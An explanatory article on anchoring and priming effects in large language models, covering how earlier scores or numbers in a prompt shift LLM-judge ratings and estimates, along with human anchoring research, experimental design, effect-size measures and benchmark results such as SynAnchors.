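# Anchoring and priming effects on the judgements and output of large language models

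## What anchoring and priming mean for a language model

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to shift toward an earlier number, score or verdict. Priming is a broader term for the influence of earlier material, such as words, examples or items already rated, on later responses. Both ideas come from the psychology of human judgement, and researchers now run similar experiments on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

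*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows such a shift. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, scored one piece of creative writing from 0 to 5 in 600 calls that differed only in a few lines of metadata. The mean score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with a line marking the piece as a revision, and 4.36 when the metadata also included an attempt number and a low score from an earlier round (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9). The prompt presented these earlier scores as real, but they had no connection to the quality of the text.

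The researchers chose this text for its strong signal, and GPT-4.1's average drop across all 20 texts in their main experiment was smaller, at 0.41 points. The drop is also an effect of the whole block of metadata, which included the attempt number as well as the score.

### How a context becomes a score

A language model takes in a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The context is everything the model has been given before it produces its next answer, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the model picks "all", that word is added to the context and the model computes new probabilities,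 with "the" now at 0.77. This repeats until the answer is complete.

Answering a question works the same way. Training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question. Developers then strengthen this tendency with instruction tuning, which is further training on questions and other instructions paired with responses.

An anchor can affect a language model's output because everything in the prompt is part of one sequence. When a model grades an essay, the scoring rules, the essay and a stray line with an earlier score all feed into the same calculation, and any of them can change the probabilities of the next token. The model may have learned to give less weight to a line that should not count, but the basic procedure does not remove it.

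In the GPT-4.1 case the change is visible at the level of a single digit. Kapetanovic and colleagues recovered the probability of each digit at the place where the score begins. Without metadata, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With the earlier score and the rest of the metadata in the context, "4" rose to 1.000 after rounding. (The judge could give decimals, which is how a first digit of 4 fits a mean of 4.36.)

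Temperature controls how the system picks a token after the model has computed the probabilities. *Request and Response*, a page of AWS documentation for Anthropic's models, defines it as the amount of randomness injected into the response. In the usual method, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the 0.926 for "5" rises to about 0.99, and at 2 it falls to about 0.78. At 0, the software takes the most probable token.

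That is why the mean score without metadata in the case above was exactly 5.00, even though a "4" had a 7% probability. The experiment ran at temperature 0, so the "4" never appeared in the scores. Token probabilities can reveal shifts that don't appear in the final scores.

Changing the temperature did not remove the effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 in their main experiment, which used eight models and 20 texts. The average drop was between 0.21 and 0.27 points at every setting, with no steady trend. Experimenters can no longer vary the temperature on some newer models. For example, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, can return an error.

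GPT-4.1 was acting here as an LLM judge, a language model that scores, labels or compares pieces of work. Developers use LLM judges to rate outputs for further training, filter content, and decide whether a draft needs another revision. An old score most easily stays in the context in revision loops, as a tag on the new draft or as a leftover from the previous round. People who build these loops often assume that each verdict is independent of the last.

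Stronger models than the study's eight judges were available in late 2026, and Anthropic had scheduled one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for retirement on November 30, 2026. It is unclear how far the result applies to current models.

### Anchoring in people

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel landed on 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

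The wheel supplied an irrelevant anchor, which carries no information about the question. An informative anchor is presented as evidence, such as a figure from a reliable source, and moving towards it can be good reasoning. The earlier score in the GPT-4.1 case falls between the two. It was random, but the judge had no information indicating this, and a human examiner who heard that a colleague had given the same essay 2 out of 5 might reasonably look again. The result therefore shows that the judge's score depended on the earlier one, but not that the judge would follow a number labelled as random.

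An anchor can also come from the person making the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for the group given 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 for the group given the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. They proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little from the partial result. Language models offer a loose parallel, because whatever a model has already written becomes part of its context.

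Anchoring has held up well in people. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average Hedges' g of 0.825, a difference between groups of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias, but it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, or when people saw a number without having to compare it with the answer. The evidence for random anchors such as the famous wheel of fortune is therefore weaker than the average suggests. Much of what worries users of language models is also closer to the second of these weaker cases, since the prompt contains a figure that the model isn't asked about.

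### Priming in people

Priming comes in several kinds, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

- Repetition priming: a word is easier to recognise if the person has met it shortly before.
- Semantic priming: a word is easier to recognise after a related one. People are generally quicker to recognise "doctor" after "nurse" than after "cat".
- Structural priming: speakers tend to reuse a sentence pattern they have just heard. After "the girl gave the dog a bone", a speaker becomes more likely to choose "the man sent his sister a letter" over "the man sent a letter to his sister".

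Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, give an example in which the prime changes the content of the response. People are more likely to connect an ambiguous stimulus with "soup" after words about food, and with "soap" after words about bathing. An experimenter can test for a similar effect in a language model by checking directly whether "soup" becomes more probable when the context is about food. Some influence of this sort is necessary, because a model whose next word did not depend on the topic would be useless. A priming effect is therefore a fault only when the earlier material should have made no difference.

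Social priming is the much bolder claim that incidental cues change people's behaviour in general, for example that words about old age make people walk more slowly, or that thinking about professors improves their trivia scores. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat such experiments as closely as possible. Twelve of the 18 attempts that involved at least one of the original authors found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was practically zero (0.002 standard deviations).

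Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge a broader meta-analysis from 2023, which concluded that the priming effect is real and survives corrections for bias. They counted only close replications because, they argue, no correction can be trusted to repair a badly biased literature. The independent replications seem the better guide. A famous social priming result is therefore a poor reason to expect the same effect in a language model. The effect can't be ruled out either, because the words in a prompt enter a model's calculation directly. The only way to find out is to test the model in question.

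The kind of priming that matters most for LLM judges is threshold priming, an idea from search-engine research. In that field, human assessors read long runs of documents and rate how relevant each one is to a query. Scholer and colleagues found that assessors who began with documents of low relevance rated later ones higher than assessors who began with more relevant documents. The early documents seem to set a threshold for judging the rest.

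### Towards the earlier item, or away from it

Assimilation is a shift towards the earlier material, and contrast is a shift away from it. The wheel of fortune produced assimilation, since a high number led to high estimates. Threshold priming is a contrast effect, because good documents at the start make later ones look worse. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, report what looks like the same effect. Their assessors judged the same documents relevant 42% of the time when the surrounding documents had been selected for likely relevance, and 54% of the time when the selection was random or favoured uncertain cases.

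The direction of the effect is hard to predict, even within a single task. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) took 400 queries from the Bing search engine and had separate groups of assessors label the same documents as Bad, Good or Perfect. Some assessors labelled a document on its own, and others labelled it right after another document for the same query. After a document they had rated Good, assessors were most likely to choose Good again, and the same held for Perfect. This assimilation effect is the opposite of what Scholer and colleagues had found. After a Bad document, however, assessors showed a contrast effect and became less likely to choose Bad.

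Shokouhi and colleagues think the two sets of findings are compatible. A long run of documents may shape an assessor's overall standard, while the last document only leads the assessor to expect the next one to be similar. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment could not test it because it varied only the last document. The explanation also does not account for the result for Bad documents.

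Chen and colleagues applied the threshold design to language models in 2024, placing either irrelevant or highly relevant passages before an identical set of middling ones. They tested two OpenAI models and two Llama 2 models, all now superseded, and mostly found contrast, though the larger Llama 2 model showed assimilation with the longest batches. The 2026 result for GPT-4.1 comes from a different set-up, in which the model saw an earlier score for the same piece instead of other items. Its scores shifted down, towards the low score. This is assimilation only in a loose sense, because the probability of a "4" was almost identical whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, and a judge following the number closely would have scored lower after the 1.0.

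### Related effects and other uses of "anchor"

An anchor is a prime in the form of a number, score or verdict that a later answer may move towards. Usage varies between fields, and several other effects can produce similar results.

- Framing is a change in how the prompt describes the same facts. In the standard example, people strongly prefer a policy that saves 200 of 600 lives to an identical one that lets 400 die. An anchor or a prime is earlier material whose presence or value the experimenter varies. Kapetanovic and colleagues count the "revision" label in their experiment as framing, which is why they tested it separately from the earlier score.
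- Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it stands, for instance first of two. Anchoring and priming depend on what the earlier material contains, so a judge can show either of them with the order held fixed.
- Sycophancy is agreeing with the user. An anchor need not be anyone's opinion, and can come from a database field or a random-number generator. When a user volunteers a score before asking for one, the two are difficult to tell apart.

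"Anchor" also has two technical meanings in evaluation work that are unrelated to bias. One is a scored example that shows a judge what, say, a 3 out of 5 looks like. It defines the scale, so it is supposed to influence the rating. The other is the fixed reference model in a benchmark built on pairwise comparisons. Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 190 match-ups, while comparing each of the others with one reference takes 19. Popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a fixed reference model, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper tests 22 reference models and finds that the best and worst performers make poor references, because comparisons with a model that beats or loses to nearly everything reveal little about how the rest compare.

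## Designing an experiment and measuring the shift

In an anchoring experiment, researchers ask a model the same question several times and change only the number that comes before it. Suppose the question is how many bridges a city has. One prompt first mentions the number 100, another mentions 400, and a third mentions no number. If the answers differ more between these prompts than between repeats of the same prompt, the number has had an effect. Most of the effort goes into making sure that nothing else differs between the prompts and deciding how far a result from a few questions applies to others.

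### Choosing the items

An item is one question, or one piece of work for a judge to score. Researchers often take items from experiments with people. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, drew 50 factual questions at random from a dataset of human anchoring studies. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote a template for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details from 200 management scenarios. Their anchoring questions, such as what share of a budget to spend on a campaign, have no correct answer, so researchers can use them to measure how far answers shift but not how accurate they are.

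The test questions need to allow the model's answers to shift. If a model can recall the exact answer, it can ignore any anchor, and an experiment made up of such questions will make it look immune. If it has no relevant knowledge, the anchor may be its only information, and following it is reasonable. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found both extremes in one model, with no shift on known facts and almost complete copying of the anchor on invented quantities. Questions on which the model has partial knowledge would be more informative, but Bose has not yet tested them.

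Questions from well-known experiments carry a further risk. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), for example, reuses 20 questions from a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman, including one about the highest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. A model may have learned the true answer in training, which would hide an anchoring effect. It may also have learned the experiment's expected result and reproduce it.

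Bose's tests of conformity suggest how large this second problem can be. In Asch's classic experiment, several of the experimenter's accomplices give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines, and about a third of participants go along with them. Bose replaced the accomplices with scripted agents. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt described a routine group task, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and told Llama 3.3 70B to be agreeable, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines and 3.8% with invented symbols. The two versions may not have been equally hard, but one would expect such a steep drop if the model was recalling the original experiment.

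Using new items and avoiding words like "anchoring" in prompts reduces the risk that a model will recognise the experiment, but doesn't remove it. Experimenters usually can't search a model's training data to confirm that an item is new, and the model may recognise the general form of an experiment even when the content is new.

### Setting the anchors

Jacowitz and Kahneman set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from people who had seen no anchor. This works badly for a model that gives the same unanchored answer every time, because both percentiles equal that answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) instead set the anchors by multiplying and dividing the true value by 1.5.

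Anchors taken from human studies can be close to the correct answer. For example, Owusu and Feldman ask how old Gandhi was when he died, with a low anchor of 64 and a high anchor of 79. He was 78, so a model whose answer moves towards the high anchor may become more accurate. An anchoring effect is a shift in the answer, which may or may not be an error.

### Random assignment when the subject is a model

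Each new call to a model starts from the context it is sent, so the same item can go through every condition and serve as its own comparison. Experiments with people usually assign anchors at random instead, because people differ from one another and someone who has just answered after a high anchor can't return to a fresh state for the low one. Malberg and colleagues and Jhang both used separate calls. If all the conditions shared one conversation, the earlier anchor and answer would still be in the context, and the model might repeat that answer.

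Experimenters should still assign anchors to items at random. In the logs of a real revision loop, low earlier scores mostly belong to weak drafts, so the old and new scores would be correlated even if the judge ignored the old one. Kapetanovic and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the earlier scores at random.

The order of the calls needs shuffling too, because providers can change a model without changing its name. An experimenter who finishes all the high-anchor calls before starting the low ones could mistake such a change for anchoring. Jhang shuffled the calls, but had to collect the data for one configuration, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, in two periods. Each period covered different items, so a difference between the periods could come from the items, the dates or a change in the service.

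Researchers don't choose the models they test at random. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight judge models, including three Llama models, and treated the eight as a fixed set in their analysis. Their average result is therefore weak evidence of how a new model would behave.

### The conditions and what they isolate

A full design for the bridge question needs at least four prompts. Each ends with the same question.

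| Condition | Sentence before the question |
|---|---|
| Control | (none) |
| Low anchor | The random-number generator stopped at 100. |
| High anchor | The random-number generator stopped at 400. |
| Unrelated number | The random-number generator is in room 7. |

Comparing a high anchor with a low one best isolates the effect of the number, because the two prompts differ only in that number. With a single anchor, the cause of a shift is harder to identify. Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test adds a question to the control prompt, such as whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87% of the budget. If the answer rises, the cause could be the number 87 or the suggestion in "more than". Asking the same question with a low number would separate the two effects.

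A control prompt with no anchor shows how far each anchor moved the answer, which the gap between the high and low answers can't show. Suppose the model answers 180 after the low anchor and 240 after the high one, a gap of 60. If it answers 200 without an anchor, the low anchor lowered the answer by 20 and the high anchor raised it by 40. If it answers 150 without an anchor, both prompts raised the answer, and something other than the anchor's value is probably affecting it.

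The prompt with the unrelated number shows the effect of adding a sentence whose number isn't a candidate answer. Without it, the experimenter can't tell whether a difference between the anchor prompts and the control comes from the anchor or from the added text. The GPT-4.1 judge described earlier has this problem, because its low score came with an attempt number. The 7 in "room 7" could itself be a weak anchor, so using several unrelated numbers is safer.

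Jhang adds one more comparison, presenting the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. The difference between the model's answers shows how much they depend on the stated source. In the random version, Jhang also asks whether the true value is higher or lower than the number, whereas Owusu and Feldman only state that a slot machine stopped on it. In people, anchoring is weaker without the higher-or-lower question, so results from the two designs are not interchangeable.

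### Why a thousand calls can count as one item

Repeated calls on one item, however many, show only how the model responds to that item.

A made-up example shows the size of the problem. Suppose the true effect of an anchor varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and individual calls on the same item vary around that item's effect with a standard deviation of 0.5. With J items and n calls per item, the standard error of the average effect is

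√(0.3²/J + 0.5²/(J × n)).

With 20 items and 100 calls per item, the standard error is 0.068. Making 1,000 calls per item lowers it only to 0.067, while spreading the original 2,000 calls over 40 items, with 50 calls each, lowers it to 0.049. Treating the 2,000 calls in the original design as independent would give a standard error of 0.013 and an interval about five times too narrow.

The usual remedy is to resample the items. The analyst calculates the effect for each item, draws a new set of the same size from these effects with replacement, and takes the average. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the 95% confidence interval. Kapetanovic and colleagues resampled their 20 texts rather than their 185,271 valid scores, drawing separately within each of four task categories.

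The choice of unit of analysis can change a conclusion. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made 12,350 calls to seven models on 30 items, five of which tested anchoring. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the average anchoring score by 0.015, on a scale from −1 to 1. An interval based on the individual combinations of model, setting and item ran from −0.026 to −0.004, which excludes zero, but a test on the five item averages gave p = 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reduction appeared on all five items. A two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, still could not have reached that threshold, because the smallest p-value it can give with five items is 0.063.

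### When the model repeats one answer

Twenty identical answers at temperature 0 are one observation copied 20 times. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by a standard error estimated from the spread of the answers. With no spread, the result is undefined if the averages are equal and infinite if they differ at all. If one answer in 20 varies, the test can be computed, but a trivial difference may appear highly significant.

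*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) asked five models to set the launch price of a new smartwatch, with 20 runs after a low anchor and 20 after a high one, and compared the results with a t-test. The anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar had a standard deviation of 0 and did not change between conditions.

The study concludes that anchoring depends on the model. That may well be true, but the data for the three models that showed no shift amount to one unchanged answer each. A different product or pair of anchors might have changed those answers. Even for GPT-4o, a significant t-test only means that the shift would probably reappear if someone ran the same smartwatch prompts again.

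Andrey Seryakov, a former CERN particle physicist who now studies AI behaviour, compares this kind of evaluation to judging whether a coin is fair from a single flip. Sampling at a higher temperature or reading the token probabilities shows more about how the model responds to each item, but neither is a substitute for testing more items.

### Varying the wording

Seryakov also borrows from physics the distinction between statistical error, which shrinks as measurements accumulate, and systematic error, which comes from the experiment's design and which more measurements don't reduce. For language models, the exact wording of the prompt is a major source of systematic error.

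According to Bose, Pagliaro's Bias Strength Index study, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), tested eight models for eleven biases and found that differences between wordings were the main source of uncertainty for most biases. Many effects that were significant when Pagliaro analysed individual trials failed a stricter test that counted each wording as one observation. The stricter test is better for claims about anchoring in general, though with only a few wordings it will miss some real effects.

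Some apparent sensitivity to wording is ordinary variation between calls. *BiAxisBias* (2026) separates the two for yes-or-no judgements of statements. The answer changed at least once in 10.5% of cases on average across three equivalent wordings of the question, and in 6.25% across three calls with an identical prompt. The number of wordings and repeats needs to match, because five wordings give the answer more chances to change than three repeats do.

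Searching for one neutral wording is unlikely to help. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* found that asking for a justification made GPT-4 less likely to favour the first option and GPT-3 more likely. Those models are long superseded, but newer work also finds that no single prompt style suits every purpose. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), more detailed prompts improved resistance to availability bias (judging by what comes easily to mind) by up to 14.9% but worsened results for overattribution by up to 8.8%.

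An experiment should use several versions of the prompt in every condition and report how much the effect varies between them. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) took a similar approach to numbers embedded in images, testing four wordings on three small models that accept images (Qwen3-VL-4B, MiniCPM-V-4 and Gemma-4-E4B). All four wordings produced a significant anchoring effect, which is stronger evidence than one large effect from a single prompt, though the size of the effect depended on the wording.

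### Rules to fix before the data arrive

An experimenter who tries several anchors, wordings and measures will probably find an effect somewhere. Publishing the hypotheses and analysis in advance, known as preregistration, limits this. Jhang's plan, published on October 22, 2026, also set the smallest effect that would count as interesting for each test. The 45 planned tests covered anchoring and several other biases. Eleven confirmed the predicted direction, but only one effect was larger than its preset minimum.

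Researchers can change a plan as long as readers can see the change. Jhang recorded later changes in dated addenda. Bose had planned a single score for how closely a model replicates each human effect, but dropped it and explained that it hid differences between the effects.

The plan should also say how the software will extract the answers. A program that takes the first number in a reply can record a repeated anchor instead of the answer, and so produce a false anchoring effect. Kraishan's program accepted only the numbers of the available options. One model, Qwen3-Instruct, still gave a raw quantity instead of an option in 7.2% of its responses, mostly on anchoring items, and Kraishan excluded these responses.

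Refusals and unreadable answers can distort a comparison if they are more common in one condition than another. In an experiment where Bose had the model divide points between two groups, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 23.8% depending on the prompt. Bose's software at first classified the refusals as formatting errors because it searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and the model used a curly one.

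Experimenters also need to check that their settings take effect. Kraishan requested three limits on the length of GPT-5.1's reasoning, but the model used an average of 116 to 118 tokens under each. A study that recorded only the requested limits would not have shown that the three conditions were nearly identical.

### Measuring the shift

The table defines seven common measures. The first three examples use the bridge question, with anchors of 100 and 400, average answers of 180 and 240, and a control average of 200.

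| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shift | Average answer with the anchor, minus the control average | 180 − 200 = −20 (low); 240 − 200 = +40 (high) |
| Anchoring index | Difference between the high- and low-anchor answers, divided by the difference between the anchors | 60 / 300 = 0.20 |
| Log anchoring index | The same, using the logarithms of the answers and anchors | ln(240/180) / ln(400/100) = 0.21 |
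| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.6): ½ × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.30 |
| Cohen's d | Difference between two averages, divided by the square root of the average of the two variances | 60 / 60 = 1.0, if both standard deviations are 60 |
| Change in acceptance rate | Share of items that pass with the anchor, minus the share that pass without it | 60% − 70% = −10 percentage points |
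| Flip rate | Share of items whose verdict changes | 12 go from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass, out of 100: 14% |

The raw shift is the easiest measure to understand because it keeps the units of the answer. For the same reason, it is a poor way to combine a question about bridges with one about populations, since the larger numbers would dominate the result. It can also hide an effect at the end of a scale. A judge that already gives a text 5 out of 5 can't go higher, so a high anchor will seem to have no effect.

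The anchoring index solves the problem of units. It is 0 if the answers don't differ and 1 if they differ by as much as the anchors do. But very different behaviours can produce the same average. In the bridge example, the model might move a fifth of the way towards the anchor every time, or it might ignore the anchor in four calls out of five and copy it in the other. Both give averages of 180 and 240. A plot of the individual answers would distinguish the two.

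The index also depends on how far apart the anchors are. If the high anchor were 4,000 and the answers still differed by 60, the index would fall to 0.015, and a model that had dismissed an absurd number would look almost immune to anchoring. Extreme answers are also a problem, so Bose reports the median index across items. In that study, 3 to 4% of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude larger than the implausibly small anchor.

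The log index measures ratios, which suits quantities that could plausibly be 50 or 5,000. It hardly differs from the ordinary index in the bridge example, but with anchors of 10 and 1,000 and answers of 20 and 200, the ordinary index is 0.18 and the log index is 0.50. The log index doesn't work for zero or negative answers and makes little sense for a rating from 0 to 5. It is also noisy when the anchors are close together. With Jhang's anchors, a chance difference of 10% between two answers produces an index of about 0.12.

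Total variation distance compares probabilities instead of final answers, so the experimenter first needs a list of candidate answers. Owusu and Feldman used nine candidates per question. They averaged each candidate's log-probability over its tokens so that longer numbers were not at a disadvantage, then rescaled the results to sum to one.

However, a distance doesn't show which way the answers shifted. If the three answers in the table are 100, 200 and 300, the change shown raises the expected answer from 210 to 250. A change from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has the same distance of 0.30 but lowers the expected answer to 170. Owusu and Feldman therefore checked separately whether the expected answer had moved towards the anchor. In their two instruction-tuned models, small Llama and Qwen models from 2024, it moved towards only 50 to 64% of the low anchors. If they had used the distance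 alone, they would have counted the other shifts as anchoring too.

The measured distance also depends on the list of candidate answers. Merging the second and third answers in the table into one gives (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9), which reduces the distance from 0.30 to 0.10 even though the model's behaviour is unchanged.

Cohen's d often isn't comparable between studies of language models, because the spread in its denominator depends on the temperature and the mix of items. At temperature 0, a single item may have no spread. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Among the judges Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger average drop than Llama 3.2 3B (0.71 points against 0.25) but a smaller d (0.44 against 0.71, ignoring the sign).

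Comparisons with people are even less safe. The average human anchoring effect is about 0.8 standard deviations, where the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between people. Kraishan reports a d of 1.89 for anchoring in models, but there the standard deviation reflects differences between averages for combinations of model, setting and item, so the larger d does not mean that the models anchor more than twice as strongly as people.

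The change in acceptance rate measures how an anchor affects decisions, which is often what matters in practice. It depends heavily on how close the scores are to the pass mark. If the pass mark is 4, a drop from 5.0 to 4.3 leaves the decision unchanged, while a drop from 4.1 to 3.9 turns a pass into a fail. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest d of the eight judges, yet its acceptance rate fell by only 3 percentage points, compared with 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

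Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the acceptance rate. In the table's example, 14 verdicts changed but the rate fell by only 10 points. The flip rate counts all 14, though some of them might have changed without the anchor. In *BiAxisBias*, two identical calls disagreed in about 4% of cases, so an experimenter needs to measure this background rate and how far the anchor raises it. It also helps to distinguish flips towards the anchor from flips away from it, and correct verdicts that became wrong from wrong ones that became correct.

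An anchor can influence a model even when the flip rate is zero. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that anchors can shift a model's predictions while the final answer remains correct. A shift that flips no answers on the items tested could still flip one on an item where two answers were nearly tied.

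## When models follow an irrelevant number in estimates

Whether a language model follows an irrelevant number depends largely on which model it is and whether it already has an answer. In tests from 2025 and 2026, small models often changed their estimates when given an irrelevant number. The estimates of three commercial models from late 2026 barely changed on average, but those models could answer most of the questions without estimating, so the tests are weak evidence of how they behave when they have to estimate.

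### Early tests and the SynAnchors benchmark

An early experiment in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with a high or a low figure as a hint. On most questions, even the stronger models gave higher answers with the high hint than with the low one. The hints included expert opinions, so some of this difference may have come from sensible use of evidence. Malberg and colleagues then tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some models. Their anchoring test used only one anchor, so it has the drawback explained earlier.

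Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on a new set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. In 60 of them, the model first chooses whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, then gives its own estimate in the same conversation. For example, it chooses whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates the number. In the other 40, the model reads an unrelated number before giving its estimate. For example, it reads that a slot machine stopped on 114, then estimates the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

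DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, drafted most of the questions. Human annotators then looked up the true answers and removed questions that common models could already answer.

For the higher-or-lower questions, the researchers collected 100 answers after a high anchor and 100 after a low one. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For the slot-machine questions, they compared answers with and without the number, which had to differ significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table gives the share of questions that met these thresholds.

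| Model | Higher-or-lower questions | Slot-machine questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
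| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Larger models generally did better. This is clearest within model families, where the share fell from 60.5% to 40.0% from the smaller to the larger Qwen2.5 model, and from 57.1% to 34.7% for the two Llama models. Other factors also matter, since the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 34.7% to 51.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini.

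The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, but DeepSeek-R1's 25.0% (25 of 100 questions) was close to GPT-4o's 27.3% (27 of 99). Huang and colleagues did not test either reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. They also told every model to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, which left the other models little room to reason in writing.

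The figures for the smallest models are less reliable than they appear because the researchers dropped a question when a model gave too few usable answers. The percentages imply that only two of the 60 higher-or-lower questions remained for Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 26 for Falcon3-7B, so the models' scores come from different sets of questions.

Another weakness of the slot-machine results is that the measure counts any change in the answer, even one away from the number. It also counts ordinary variation between calls. A model that answers 100 half the time and 150 the other half would show an average change of 21% between two identical prompts. The significance test filters out most such cases, but it can't show that the number, rather than the rest of the added sentence, caused the change, because the researchers did not test a sentence without a number. The percentages are best read as the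 share of questions on which adding the sentence changed the answer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models anchor at least as strongly as people, whose anchoring index they put at 0.4 to 0.6. Six of the eleven models averaged above 0.4, but the three strongest models, GPT-4o (0.34), Qwen3-235B (0.32) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.28), averaged below it. These averages may overstate anchoring, because the researchers ignored the sign of the index and so also counted shifts away from the anchor.

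Some of the questions have no correct answer. Jhang reviewed the 60 higher-or-lower questions for a later experiment and found 24 unsuitable, 19 of them because they asked about matters such as personal preferences, bargaining or pay. A shift in the answer to such a question may still matter, but it doesn't show that the anchor kept the model from giving a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

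### Certainty and accuracy

Owusu and Feldman tested whether a model's answer without an anchor can predict how far an anchor will move it. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each in three versions: base, instruction-tuned, and distilled (trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1). The anchor was always a slot-machine number placed before the question.

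For each of the 50 questions, they defined certainty as the highest probability the model gave any of the nine candidate answers without an anchor. A model that gives 70 a probability of 0.9 as Gandhi's age at death is as certain as one that gives 0.9 to the correct answer, 78. They measured accuracy separately, as the distance between the model's expected answer and the true one.

Certainty predicted how well a model resisted the anchor. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the total variation distance was about 0.04 lower in the main analysis and 0.05 lower in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Accuracy had no detectable effect once certainty was taken into account (p = 0.48 and 0.74), so a confidently wrong model resisted the anchor about as well as a confidently right one. The main results also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

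Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor always divides the odds of the model's preferred answer by 2.7. If that answer starts with a probability of 0.50, it falls to 0.27. If it starts at 0.95, it falls only to 0.88, about a third as far. So the result doesn't show that a model processes an anchor differently when it is certain. Low certainty would still be a useful warning sign, since a user can measure it without knowing the correct answer.

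The relationship was stronger after further training. For the two base models together, the slope was −0.012, which could easily be chance. It was about −0.084 for the instruction-tuned models and −0.066 for the distilled ones. Owusu and Feldman suggest that certainty does matter within each base model, but that the two models' certainty scores aren't comparable.

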